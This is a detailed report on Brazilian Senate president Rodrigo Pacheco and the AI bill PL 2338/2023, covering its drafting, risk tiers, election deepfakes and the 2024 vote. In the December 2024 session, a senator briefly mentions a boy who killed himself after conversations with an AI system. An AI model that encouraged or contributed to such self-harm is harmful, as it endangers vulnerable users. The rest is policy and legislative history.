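# Rodrigo Pacheco on AI Regulation in Brazil, 2022 to 2026

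## The committee of jurists and the first case for a law, 2022 to 2023

Rodrigo Pacheco is a Brazilian lawyer and politician who represented the state of Minas Gerais in the federal Senate and presided over it from February 2021 to February 2025. He is the formal author of PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill). The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Pacheco joined the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending, in September 2026. Before then, he argued that Brazil needed a law on AI, giving different reasons on different occasions. It is sometimes hard to tell which arguments are his, because a group of jurists wrote the bill, another senator rewrote it, and colleagues sometimes spoke in his place.

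### What a Senate president controls

The president of the Senate, who also presides over Congress, sends bills to committees and decides which bills reach the floor and when. He can also set up committees of outside experts by signing an act. In February 2022, Pacheco's Act No. 3 created a committee of jurists to update the 1950 law on impeachable offences (Senado Federal, 2022), and his Act No. 4 created the committee on AI.

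An ordinary bill can start in either house of Congress. Committees usually examine it first, and a rapporteur, the legislator who reports on it, may propose amendments or a full substitute text. After a vote, the bill goes to the other house for review. If the second house changes it, the first decides whether to accept the changes, and the president of the Republic then signs or vetoes the result. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the AI bill, records its filing in May 2023, review by a special committee from August 2023, the Senate floor vote in December 2024 and dispatch to the Chamber in March 2025.

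### Eighteen jurists and an absent president

The Chamber acted first, passing PL 21/2020, a short bill of principles by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, under a fast-track procedure in September 2021. The Senate had two AI bills of its own, and on 3 February 2022 it joined them with the Chamber's bill. Two weeks later Pacheco created the committee of jurists to draft a single substitute for all three. Senator Eduardo Gomes had suggested the committee, according to Pacheco (2023) in *Brazil*, an English translation of the later bill and its justification. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, presided over the eighteen members, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was their rapporteur.

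Pacheco had flu and missed the committee's opening on 30 March 2022, so Gomes passed on his greeting. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) prints the greeting under Gomes's name and without quotation marks, so it can't be treated as verbatim, but it is the closest thing to a statement by Pacheco from the launch. According to the greeting, AI already influenced public and private life, largely to society's benefit, but its consequences were not always positive, and the field had grown so fast that the time had come to regulate its use in Brazil. Congress would have to ask how new technologies affect citizenship and democracy, who bears legal responsibility when AI causes or mediates an event, and how to combat the discriminatory and racist potential of algorithms such as facial recognition.

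All of these questions concern harm, and the greeting does not mention investment or innovation. The jurists added that part of the case at the same meeting, when Mendes told her colleagues that sound regulation was also essential to the legal certainty that investment and innovation require.

On 9 June 2022 the committee began a two-day international seminar. The programme in Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists Pacheco first among the opening speakers, but the transcript shows that he did not speak. Gomes explained that Pacheco was meeting with the leadership of the Chamber and government ministers, passed on Pacheco's greetings, and announced that the committee would get another 120 days. Gomes then gave his own speech, which included a line about dreaming of AI's marvels and fearing its power.

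At the same session, Cueva explained why the committee existed. Critics had faulted PL 21/2020 for vague principles and for a liability rule that made compensation depend on fault, which Cueva thought ran against the trend abroad. Because of these uncertainties, he said, the Senate president had asked for help with a replacement. Cueva also described both sides of the general dispute over regulation, that state intervention while the technology is young may inhibit innovation, and that the lack of a legal framework discourages investment by leaving companies unsure of the rules.

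The jurists held four days of public hearings, received 102 written submissions and asked the Senate's legislative consultants for a study of regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. They agreed on a text on 1 December 2022 and met for the last time on 6 December. According to the transcript of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Reunião 06/12/2022* (2022), they were about to hand Pacheco a report of more than 900 pages. Cueva's written speech for the occasion, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), described the draft as a balance that would regulate without suffocating. MundoCoop, a trade publication for cooperatives, confirmed that Pacheco received the draft that month. He made no known statement on receiving it.

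### The filing and the claim of "no trade-off"

On 3 May 2023 Pacheco filed the draft as a new bill under his own name, although the committee's task had been to write a substitute for bills already in the Senate. He gave no reason for the change in the justification, the signed memorandum that accompanies a Brazilian bill. There he presented the text as the jurists' work, thanked them by name and asked fellow senators to improve it. *Draft bill introduced to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), from IDP, the institute where Mendes teaches, also credited the committee with the text.

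The choice gave the Senate the last word on amendments, which belongs to the house where a bill begins. PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, so the Chamber would have had the last word on any Senate rewrite of it. One can only guess whether Pacheco had this in mind.

There is no known speech by Pacheco from the day he filed the bill. MercoPress' *Bill to regulate AI submitted at Brazil's Senate* (2023) took its quotations from the bill. It also noted that the Chamber had just postponed a vote on a separate bill about social media platforms (PL 2630/2020), but Pacheco's justification does not connect the two.

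In the bill's justification of May 2023, Pacheco argues that AI systems already affect people every day, from the advertising they see to decisions on their credit and public benefits. He says individuals need rights because they are the weakest party in these dealings, while companies need to know how the authorities will interpret the rules. In his view, governance duties and a supervisor give companies that legal certainty, which supports innovation. He therefore bases the bill on the premise that there is "no trade-off" between protecting rights, work and human dignity and creating new value chains.

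Pacheco signed the justification, but its reasoning came from the jurists. According to the Senado Federal transcript of their last meeting, Bruno Bioni, one of the members, praised the draft for demystifying certain trade-offs. He called the human person the most vulnerable link, gave credit and income-transfer programmes as examples, and then discussed legal certainty and predictability. The justification repeats these points in nearly the same order and partly in the same words. The parts recognisably Pacheco's own are the first-person account of how he set up the committee, the thanks, and the decision to present the text.

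The premise also goes further than the committee's discussions did. Bioni had said only that some choices that seem to be rivals turn out to be compatible. Another member, Ana Frazão, had told her colleagues at the opening meeting that regulating AI means managing a series of trade-offs, according to the Senado Federal minutes. The claim of "no trade-off" seems right only if uncertainty about the law costs companies more than the new duties would. That is an empirical question, and the justification gives no estimate of either cost. The bill's design is meant to keep the duties light where the danger is small.

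### How the original text tries to do both

This design is risk-based regulation, meaning that the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Article 1 states two aims, to protect fundamental rights and to ensure safe and reliable systems, for the benefit of the person, democracy, and scientific and technological development. Presenting the draft in Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022), Mendes described three pillars: rights for affected people, a grading of risks, and governance duties for companies.

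Anyone affected by an AI system, however it is graded, has the right to know in advance that they are dealing with one, to obtain an explanation of its output, and to be protected against discrimination and misuse of personal data. If a decision has legal effects or a significant impact, the person may also contest it and ask for a human to review it.

The provider, meaning the person or company that develops a system, must assess the risk of every system before putting it on the market. The highest grade, "excessive risk", means a ban. It covers subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end, and the illegitimate or disproportionate use by public bodies of a universal social score to decide access to services. Live facial recognition in public spaces is nearly banned. The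 police could use it only under a specific federal law, with a judge's authorisation, and for a short list of purposes.

The bill classes fourteen uses as high risk, including credit scoring, medical diagnosis, school admissions, criminal investigation, border control and the running of water and electricity networks. Providers and operators of high-risk systems have heavier duties and must compensate for harm even without fault, to the extent of their part in it. For all other systems, the bill presumes the company is at fault unless it proves otherwise. Even low-risk systems require the initial assessment, basic transparency and data management.

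Mendes explained that the committee had meant the high-risk list to be closed rather than illustrative, so that companies could be certain whether they fell under it. But article 18 lets the supervisory authority add new cases after public consultation and a regulatory impact analysis. This keeps the law adaptable but gives companies somewhat less of the certainty on which the innovation argument relies.

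The bill lets the executive branch designate that authority. (The Brazilian Report, an English-language news outlet, described a new agency linked to the president's office, but the bill does not specify this.) The authority would write the detailed rules, carry out inspections, and impose penalties ranging from a warning to suspension of the system. Fines could reach R$50 million per infraction, and a company's fine also could not exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

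The measures for innovation take up five of the bill's 45 articles. Four deal with regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems arranged with the regulator. Participants stay liable for any damage to third parties, and the articles do not specify which duties a trial would relax. The fifth allows research institutions, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to mine copyrighted works for data under certain conditions. Elsewhere, the bill lets the authority set separate conditions for small companies and startups. This direct help for innovators is modest. Most of the promised benefit has to come from predictability, which depends on unwritten rules and an authority that the executive had not yet named.

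### A worked case: screening job applicants

Suppose a software firm develops a program that ranks CVs, and a retail chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The firm is the provider and the chain is the "operator", the bill's word for anyone who uses a system for more than private purposes. The program is high risk because Article 17 lists recruitment, screening and the evaluation of candidates as high-risk uses.

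Before launch, a qualified and functionally independent team would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The team would record the known and foreseeable risks, their likelihood and severity, the results of tests for discrimination, and the measures taken in response. The firm would share the assessment with the authority, publish its conclusions except for trade secrets, and keep it up to date while the program was in use. The firm would also need technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, checks on the training data for bias, and staff able to overrule the program or switch it off.

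An applicant would be told beforehand that the selection uses an AI system and what role people play in it. If she did not get an interview, she could ask for the main factors behind her ranking. The company would have to answer free of charge and in plain language within fifteen days, a deadline it could extend once by another fifteen. She could also correct wrong data, contest the result and request human review. If human review proved impossible, the company would have to re-examine the decision by some other effective means.

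Suppose the program marks down applicants with long commutes, and this mostly excludes people from poor districts. The criterion looks neutral, but the bill also covers indirect discrimination, so the companies would have to show a reasonable and legitimate justification for using it. If they failed and an applicant suffered damage, they would owe her compensation without her having to prove carelessness. They could also face a fine.

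The case illustrates both halves of Pacheco's argument. The applicant gains remedies she can use, and the firm knows its category before it sells a licence. But the firm also pays for the assessment, logs, tests and replies to applicants, and a small developer would probably feel those costs well before any benefit from legal certainty.

### A draft as old as ChatGPT

In May 2023, within weeks of the filing, The Brazilian Report wrote that experts considered the bill "born dated". It had been drafted before the boom in ChatGPT and other large language models, which generate text on request, and might be ineffective against the problems they raise.

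The dates support this objection. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the jurists approved their text the next day. The wording also partly supports it. The bill defines an AI system by its "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and does not mention generated text or images. Its high-risk list is based on fixed purposes such as hiring or lending, whereas a chatbot can serve almost any purpose. The draft does address such systems, though. Article 13 requires providers of general-purpose AI to include intended uses in their first assessment, and article 18 allows the authority to extend the list. If someone built the CV program on a language model, every duty in the example above would still apply. The draft leaves a gap for harms outside the listed uses, such as fabricated images.

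No direct reply by Pacheco or the jurists is known, but some of their earlier remarks suggest they expected the draft to be revised. Cueva had warned at the launch that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet formulated. At the last meeting, Thiago Sombra, another member, called the draft a starting point that would need changes in Congress. Pacheco's request for improvements also suggests that he expected revision.

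On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created the temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject, according to Eduardo Gomes's report as rapporteur. It did so because of the variety of AI bills then before the house, according to Senado Federal's record of a special session in 2024. The next day the Senate's presidency joined Pacheco's bill with five others and sent them all to the CTIA, which had up to 120 days for the task, according to Senado Federal's *Reunião 24/04/2024* (2024). Gomes, who knew the bill well, became its rapporteur on 23 August.

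## Elections, deepfakes and missed deadlines, January to November 2024

The CTIA did not finish in 120 days, and the Senate extended its deadline to April 2024. In January, Pacheco told the Brazil Economic Forum in Zurich that he expected both the committee and the full Senate to consider his bill by then. He said the bill had basically 45 articles, "precisely so that there is a limit in relation to artificial intelligence".

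Correio Braziliense's *IA ganha destaque no debate do Congresso* (2024) reported these remarks and added that the limits would first apply in October's municipal elections. The reporter made that connection; in the quoted remarks, Pacheco gives a date and a purpose but does not mention elections.

When Pacheco spoke in Zurich, it was already too late for the bill to protect the October 2024 elections. After a Senate vote in April, the Chamber would still have had to pass it, and article 45 of the original text delays its entry into force until a year after publication. Brazil's constitution also prevents changes to the electoral process from applying to any election held within a year of the new law.

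### The harms Pacheco named

In April 2024, Pacheco defended rules for social media platforms as "not censorship" and warned of disinformation, hatred, violence and attacks on institutions, Agência Brasil reported (Craide, 2024). This was his clearest statement of the year on disinformation, but it concerned PL 2630/2020, the platforms bill, not his own AI bill.

On 9 July, at a National Transport Confederation event, he said that the only thing more dangerous than artificial intelligence was "human stupidity", according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). He called AI a very sensitive matter and said it was a mistake to think the technology should go without legislative oversight.

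Ten days later a computer failure stopped banks and airports around the world. Pacheco said that it reinforced the need to regulate AI and called for a "clearer, safer and more adequate" setting for the use of virtual tools. It was a weak example, because the failure came from a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, and a law on AI would not have prevented it. Souza, Gonçalves and Lessa (2024) reported his comment in *Uma aldeia global muito vulnerável* and then mentioned the many fictitious videos of public figures. That example is theirs, though a quick reader could take it for Pacheco's.

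None of these remarks mentions a deepfake, a deceived voter or a candidate's damaged reputation. Others made that argument. At a CTIA hearing in October 2023, the electoral lawyer Diogo Rais said that AI increases the quantity of disinformation, improves its form, makes it more convincing and helps target it at particular groups. He said that a person shown in a false video has to ask others to believe him over their own eyes. He also saw a democratic use for AI, such as avatars that explain a candidate's programme, provided voters know they are talking to an avatar. The transcript is Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

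Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, argued for the bill itself in June 2024. He said it had become fairly simple to generate false interviews from footage of public figures. He thought such fakes were much more dangerous than the fake news Brazil already knew.

### The court acts first

Correio Braziliense reported that by January 2024 the Federal Police suspected people had used AI to fake audio in at least three states, Amazonas, Rio Grande do Sul and Sergipe. Those who said they were victims included mayors expected to seek re-election.

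The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs Brazil's elections and issues binding rules for them. Its president at the time, Alexandre de Moraes, had argued in late 2023 that fines would not deter a campaign that expected to win by cheating. He thought the only adequate penalties were removal from the race or from office and a ban on running again. The court held public hearings on its draft rules in January 2024 and approved them on 27 February.

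The resolution requires a label on campaign material made or altered with AI, apart from minor edits such as improving image quality. Campaigns may use chatbots, but a chatbot may not pretend to be the candidate or another real person. The resolution bans deepfakes outright, as Congresso em Foco's *Janja é vítima de vídeo falso com inteligência artificial* later recalled. Nobody may use synthetic audio or video of a person to harm or favour a candidacy, even with that person's consent. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the registration to run or, after the election, the office. Platforms are jointly liable if they fail to take down certain kinds of unlawful content immediately during the election period.

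Congresso em Foco reported in March 2024 that the court had shown Pacheco the rules before approving them, but did not give his reaction. It said senators wanted a clear law on the subject. It also reported that on 20 March Senator Marcelo Castro, rapporteur of a proposed new Electoral Code, had copied the label requirement and the limit on chatbots into his draft. Congress therefore had a second bill, separate from Pacheco's, that could have turned part of the court's resolution into law.

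Of the remarks above, Pacheco's July comment about legislative oversight comes closest to a view on whether the court or Congress should make such rules. It probably implies a preference for Congress, but he was speaking of AI in general and the quoted words do not mention the TSE. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, was more direct. He told the CTIA on 4 July that people of every political current already feared decisions by single judges in the absence of legislation. He called the existing situation the worst regulation of all, with a few people giving orders to everyone. Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records the speech. Gomes was making an argument for a law that opponents of the court could accept, and it should not be attributed to Pacheco.

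The TSE wrote its AI rules into a standing resolution on campaign advertising, which it revises by 5 March of each election year, so the label and the deepfake ban were the starting point for the general elections of October 2026. *Eleições 2026* (Dantas, 2026) described the court's role in that contest as growing, partly because of disinformation and the use of AI in campaigns. O Popular's *Congresso entra em recesso sem votar 6x1, taxa das blusinhas* reported that Congress had gone into its July recess without voting on AI regulation. A second election cycle therefore depended on the court's rules.

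### A false video five days before the vote

Suppose a campaign worker uses a commercial generator to fake a video of a rival candidate for mayor admitting to taking bribes. The worker posts it on a social network on the Tuesday before a Sunday election.

Under the bill as Pacheco filed it, the generator may not count as an AI system at all, because the definition does not mention generated images. If it does count, it would probably fall outside the high-risk list. The rival campaign would be an operator, so the candidate could sue it for damages, and the campaign would have to prove that it was not at fault. Damages would help somewhat, but they would arrive long after the vote. The right to know that one is dealing with an AI system does little for voters, who are only watching a video. The bill does not require anyone to label the video or require the social network to remove it.

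The substitute text that Gomes published on 7 June 2024 was not much better for her, and it was worse in one respect, because she would lose the presumption that the campaign was at fault. Gomes explained that the text created no new rules on civil liability and only referred to existing law. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, praised it for including the integrity of information among its values, but called it "timid" because it did not deal directly with deepfakes, which could harm private individuals as well as public figures. Both spoke at a special session of the Senate on 11 June, transcribed in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024).

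The version that the Senate passed in December addressed the problem more directly. It would require systems that generate synthetic content to attach an identifier that others could use to check the content's authenticity or origin, under regulations still to come. In practice, this duty falls on the generator's developer. If the identifier survived, it would help a journalist or an electoral judge quickly establish that the video was fake. Someone could defeat the measure by filming the video off a screen or making it with a tool that didn't comply with the law.

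The TSE's rules cover the main players in those five days. The rival campaign breaks the ban if it uses the video, even with a label. The social network must remove the video or share liability for it. If the court connects the video to the rival candidate, he can lose his registration, or his office if he has already won. The rules are weaker against an anonymous creator or copies shared in private messages, but no version of the bill would work better in those cases.

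This makes the election a poor reason for Pacheco's bill in particular. At the June session, Rony Vainzof, a lawyer speaking for the São Paulo trade federation Fecomercio, accepted that deepfakes made for unlawful purposes needed regulation, but thought lawmakers could regulate them context by context, as the TSE had just done for elections. Mateus Naves, an electoral lawyer interviewed by Correio Braziliense, noted that Brazilian law already prohibited false information and defamation in campaigns, with or without AI.

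The argument for a statute is stronger outside campaigns. If the same video appeared a year after the election, or showed a schoolteacher instead of a candidate, the TSE's rules would not apply. Brant's objection concerned this gap, which the June text did not close.

### From April to December

April passed without a vote. The special session of 11 June was supposed to be one of the last steps, and Gomes closed it by announcing a committee vote for the next day and a full Senate vote for the following Tuesday. Pacheco did not speak at the session, though Gomes thanked him for his support.

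Several invited speakers wanted more time. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, thought the new text was much better than the first version but not yet ready for a vote. She worried that complex and costly duties would favour large companies. Marcelo Almeida of the software association Abes complained that the bill now had 74 articles and that about 95% of it dealt with rights, duties and obligations. Vainzof asked whether having a law by the end of the year was worth the risks.

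Ana Frazão, one of the original jurists, had argued earlier in the session that Congress could not wait, because the harms were already real, including in elections, and some practices might soon be too entrenched to reverse. Gomes agreed with Kaufman and Almeida that the text needed adjustments but saw no reason to stop for them. He said that shelving a bill had never improved one, and that there would be further chances to amend the text on the Senate floor and then in the Chamber.

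On the morning of 12 June, the Senate's Committee for the Defence of Democracy held a hearing on AI and elections. The chair said the vote on the AI bill would take place that afternoon and called Pacheco a strong defender of it, according to the Senate transcript. The vote did not happen. Gomes filed a new report on 18 June, and the members took time to study it. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, asked for and got five more public hearings.

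By 4 July senators had proposed 129 amendments. Viana told the committee that he hoped to meet Pacheco's request for a vote in the week of 15 July, just before the recess, and set the committee's own vote for 9 July. At the same meeting, Gomes said the bill was neither the "fake news bill", which the Chamber had yet to discuss, nor the new Electoral Code, and that both would be considered at the proper time. Any link between AI regulation and the coming election had by then become a liability for him, because it encouraged the suspicion that the bill was about controlling speech.

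Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) shows Viana announcing near the start of the 9 July meeting that the committee would not vote until senators had clarified every disputed point. He blamed some of the trouble on people who were alleging censorship to win followers and money on social media. He also defended the delay by saying that a very controversial text would fail on the Senate floor or in the Chamber.

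Senator Izalci Lucas welcomed the delay. He objected mainly that the bill would hold back startups whose young founders could do the same work from other countries. He also wondered whether the hurry came from the TSE and the Supreme Court, for reasons unrelated to innovation, but offered no evidence. Senator Marcos Rogério objected that AI was the smaller part of the text and that much of it concerned online networks and disinformation.

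That same July morning, at the transport event, Pacheco had called for a vote before the recess. Congresso em Foco reported that Viana, the committee's chair, thought a vote before the October municipal elections very unlikely because senators would be away supporting candidates in their home states. Gomes still considered an agreement possible. In January, the press had presented the elections as the reason to finish quickly.

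The dispute also showed a limit on Pacheco's power. As Senate president, he could set the floor agenda, but the bill had to pass through the CTIA first, and Viana decided when the CTIA would vote. Pontes, who often presided over CTIA hearings, said in an interview published on 22 July that it was silly to want to move very fast, according to Congresso em Foco's *Inteligência artificial*.

The committee met again on 4 September, and Brazilians voted on 6 and 27 October under the TSE's rules. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação* reported that the committee postponed its vote again in early December, although Pacheco had already put the bill on the floor agenda for Thursday, 5 December. When the committee met that Thursday, Viana credited Pacheco with working personally for a consensus on several occasions.

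## The December 2024 vote and the charge of censorship

By December 2024, the opposition's main complaint about the AI bill was that the state could use it to control what people wrote online. Pacheco had answered a similar charge about a different bill in April.

### The April remark and the bill it concerned

On 8 April 2024 Pacheco said at a press conference that regulation of social media platforms was inevitable. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, had spent the previous days attacking the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes over his rulings. Pacheco was defending PL 2630/2020, which supporters called the "fake news bill" and opponents called the "censorship bill". The Senate had passed it in 2020, and Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that he pressed the Chamber to vote on it.

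Here he said the rules were "not censorship" and did not limit freedom of expression. According to Craide, he said they would stop the indiscriminate "capture of minds" and thought platforms had a civic duty not to let their services become a free-for-all.

Pacheco also argued that without a law on social media, judges have to settle these disputes themselves, and that when they act against attacks on democracy, some people see it as censorship. This is a reasonable case for having Congress set the rules, but those rules could still be unfair, since a statute can restrict speech just as a judge's ruling can.

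People understandably conflated the platforms bill, PL 2630/2020, with the AI bill. That same week Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled the government's relations with Congress, called for the AI bill to pass while denouncing Musk's attacks. The AI bill also came to include provisions on social media. A senator who had opposed the platforms bill could reasonably suspect that its supporters were trying again through the AI bill.

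### What the opposition objected to

The suspicion rested on a few provisions of the draft from the end of November. Article 14 classed the AI systems of internet applications as high risk, including the algorithms that social networks use to select and spread posts. Article 15 listed what the regulator should consider when adding high-risk uses, including risks to freedom of expression, the democratic process, political pluralism and "information integrity", roughly the reliability of the information people receive. Article 31 applied similar ideas to generative AI. The draft also set up a national system of regulators, the SIA, to enforce the law.

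No senator spelled out how these provisions would lead to censorship, but the worry was probably that networks would hide posts without any order from the regulator. A network with a high-risk algorithm would have to assess and reduce the dangers it posed. If one of those dangers was harm to information integrity, the safest course would be to hide disputed posts.

Senator Eduardo Girão made the charge most bluntly. On 10 December he said the high-risk category was so vague that the government could intervene directly in online content, which he called "disguised censorship". He also feared that the executive could make rules without Congress, and complained that senators had not yet seen the final wording. Senator Esperidião Amin was worried about the regulator, the SIA, and said that when he saw its name he thought George Orwell's Big Brother was being born. Senator Magno Malta distrusted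 the SIA for nearly the opposite reason, that Brazil's existing agencies fail to supervise anything. All three speeches are in Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024).

Some of the bill's supporters added to the suspicion. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues told the CTIA that information integrity was in the bill chiefly to combat deepfakes, manipulation and the spread of lies. On 10 December, Senator Teresa Leitão asked whether the bill's controls would be enough to prevent another attack like that of 8 January 2023, which she linked to false news and extremist profiles on social networks. Senator Humberto Costa read the principle more narrowly, saying it concerned what an AI system produces, such as an article someone has asked it to write, not who shares the article. His reading fits a law on AI better, but opponents had also heard Rodrigues and Leitão.

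### What Gomes took out

On the morning of 5 December, Gomes read the CTIA a list of changes, recorded in Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Rogerio Marinho, an opposition leader, later said that he and Senator Marcos Rogério had been working on the text with Gomes until minutes before the committee voted. Gomes was well placed to negotiate with the opposition because he belonged to it and had been Jair Bolsonaro's government leader in Congress.

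The table shows what happened to the provisions on speech.

| Provision | End of November | Text passed on 10 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems of internet applications | High risk | Off the list |
| Information integrity as a ground for naming new high-risk uses | Included | Removed |
| Article 31, on generative AI and information integrity | Included | Deleted |
| Information integrity as a founding principle, with a definition | Included | Kept |
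| Information integrity in the rules on reporting serious incidents | Included | Kept |
| Clause against readings that restrict free expression | Absent | Added as article 77 |

Gomes said that the entry on internet applications had been too generic and could have had undesirable effects on freedom of expression. The new article 77 came from an amendment by Marcos Rogério, who had complained in July that too much of the text dealt with online networks.

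Other changes eased the rules for companies. The preliminary risk assessment, which the original bill required for every system, became a recommended practice. Regulators would have to justify any addition to the high-risk list. An industry's existing regulator would apply the law, and the general authority would act only in industries without one. Gomes also made explicit a ban on systems designed to produce or spread child sexual abuse material.

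The committee approved the text without a recorded objection and asked for urgency, a procedure that sends a bill to the full Senate faster.

### The session of 5 December

Pacheco opened the plenary session at eleven that same morning with the AI bill on the agenda. Girão, who had just returned from a conference in Madrid on freedom of expression, spoke first. He accused the Supreme Court of censorship and said Brazil had had enough of "superagencies" that try to decide what is true. When the AI bill came up, he asked Pacheco to postpone the vote to some time in the following two weeks, because most senators had not sat on the committee and needed time to study the text. Malta and Jorge Seif also wanted more time. Plínio Valério objected that only 51 senators were registered as present to decide something that would affect millions of people.

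Unlike some others on the right, who wanted to wait, Senator Damares Alves said she was in a hurry because of the dangers to children. She mentioned a boy who had killed himself after conversations with an AI system.

Pacheco proposed a compromise in which the Senate would approve the urgency request that day and vote on the bill itself the following Tuesday, giving senators what he thought was a reasonable time to read it. He made no argument about the bill's content, then or later in the session (Senado Federal, *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária*, 2024).

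Other senators addressed the charge of censorship. Senator Dr. Hiran predicted that people who had not read the text would accuse its supporters of voting to control the media, and said the bill did the opposite. Viana said it did not restrict free expression or what people share in private channels, groups and social networks. Marcos Rogério and Marinho had more credibility because they had negotiated for the critics. Both said the text had improved a great deal, and Marinho promised opposition senators a technical note on the changes before Tuesday.

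Randolfe Rodrigues suspected that those asking for more time wanted no regulation at all. Seif denied it and said he just needed to read the text before voting. Gomes said that about 70% of the colleagues who had questioned him or circulated news about the bill since the day before had their facts wrong, which was a good reason to give them the weekend to read the bill.

After the Senate approved urgency, Girão raised a point of order. He said the rules required the bill to wait until the second ordinary session after the urgency vote, which meant Wednesday. Pacheco replied that the Senate often waived this rule by agreement, sometimes for bills that Girão himself cared about. He had planned to hold the vote that day and had already agreed to postpone it. He recorded Girão's dissent and kept the vote on Tuesday.

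### The session of 10 December

On Tuesday Girão tried again, asking for a special debate the following Monday with eleven business bodies, including the software association Abes and the National Confederation of Industry, and a vote the day after. Pacheco refused because he considered the discussion "absolutely mature". He listed twelve public hearings by the jurists, fourteen by the CTIA and the special session of 11 June, and added that senators had had several days with the text.

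Pacheco's reply answered the complaint about haste fairly well, though not completely. All the hearings took place before Gomes rewrote the provisions on speech, so none covered the final compromise. But most of the late changes removed things that the critics disliked, and a deletion takes less time to study than a new rule. The reply did not address the charge of censorship.

Gomes then recommended rejecting all 31 pending floor amendments. One would have removed every mention of information integrity. Others would have restored the deleted provisions, including the high-risk entry for internet applications. The parties had agreed to withdraw their requests for separate votes on particular clauses, on the understanding that the Chamber could still improve the text.

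Amin got one change. He argued that under the constitution only the president of the Republic can propose new government bodies, so Congress could not create the SIA itself. Gomes agreed to say that the executive "is authorised" to establish it.

Pacheco left the chair during Girão's main speech, and Senator Weverton presided over the rest of the debate and the vote. Viana replied to Girão that "not a line" in the bill endangered free expression. He acknowledged that an earlier version might have brought in rules for social networks. Because he agreed with the objectors, he had suspended a committee meeting so that Gomes could remove those passages.

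Viana then weakened his case by saying that the makers of AI should have to build systems that automatically remove offensive content, or content that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. Most people would accept the second aim, but a duty to remove anything "offensive" is close to what Girão feared and does not match Viana's own description of the bill.

The vote was symbolic: senators in favour stay as they are, and the chair notes only those who object. Weverton noted three objections, from Girão, Cleitinho and Hamilton Mourão, and Malta later asked for his vote against to be added. Cleitinho and Mourão had not spoken in the debate, so their votes can't simply be attributed to the censorship charge. Because supporters were not counted, the result doesn't show that the other 77 senators were in favour.

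After returning to the chair, Pacheco thanked Gomes, Viana, Marcos Pontes and the jurists. Senator Alessandro Vieira then said that the talk of censorship had nothing to do with the approved text, and that if Congress did not legislate, the courts would fill the gap, much as Pacheco had argued in April. Pacheco did not address either point. He praised Vieira for his "important initiative", PL 2630/2020, and promised to speak to the Chamber's president about Vieira's separate bill on protecting children online.

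Pacheco therefore left Gomes and Viana to answer the charge of censorship in both sessions, and managed the procedure himself. This may have made tactical sense, since Gomes could reassure the opposition as one of its own members, while Pacheco was publicly committed to the platforms bill. Pacheco praised that bill minutes after colleagues had insisted that the AI bill was not about social media, which can't have helped to keep the two bills separate.

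### Do the changes answer the charge?

The changes made before the Senate vote mostly addressed the charge of censorship. For example, a social network's algorithm might recommend a post containing a false but lawful claim about a vaccine to thousands of people. The November draft classed the algorithm as high risk, so the network would have had reason to suppress the post to protect itself. The text the Senate passed leaves the algorithm off the high-risk list. It still mentions information integrity among the law's principles, but that does not by itself require anyone to remove anything.

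Some of the worry about censorship remains. Gomes insisted on keeping the high-risk list open so that regulators could add unforeseen uses. To bring recommendation algorithms back, regulators would have to give reasons, rely on a criterion other than the deleted one, and overcome the barrier in article 77. This power falls far short of "disguised censorship", but it leaves some room for interpretation, and a principle in article 2 can influence how officials and judges interpret the rest of a law.

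The change to the SIA deals only with Amin's constitutional point, since an authorised regulator would have the same powers as a mandatory one. Two of the rejected amendments had been proposed on the grounds that the text concentrated too much power in the general authority. Gomes answered that this authority would only fill gaps where no other regulator existed, but social media may well be one of those gaps.

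To protect speech from the regulator, the Senate deleted a criterion from article 15 that covered threats to freedom of expression as well as to information integrity. An AI system that silenced lawful speech on a large scale would have met that criterion, so the deletion also removed one means of protecting speech from AI.

Senator Rogério Carvalho of the governing Workers' Party had proposed a narrower high-risk entry to protect children, covering large-scale distribution of content on services that attract them, but it was also defeated. Damares Alves, a conservative, had supported it. She said they had come under heavy pressure that day and that she accepted the defeat only because Vieira's separate bill on children was already before the Chamber.

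### Who was satisfied with the text

Pacheco had argued in 2023 that Brazil could protect rights and encourage innovation with "no trade-off" between them. But in his report of 10 December, Gomes said he had reduced the chapter on rights to balance protection against innovation. He had trimmed the rights that apply to all systems and kept most of the stronger ones for high-risk systems. The original bill had granted its basic rights regardless of a system's risk grade. The Senate had made a trade-off, which was sensible if lower-risk systems really do little harm.

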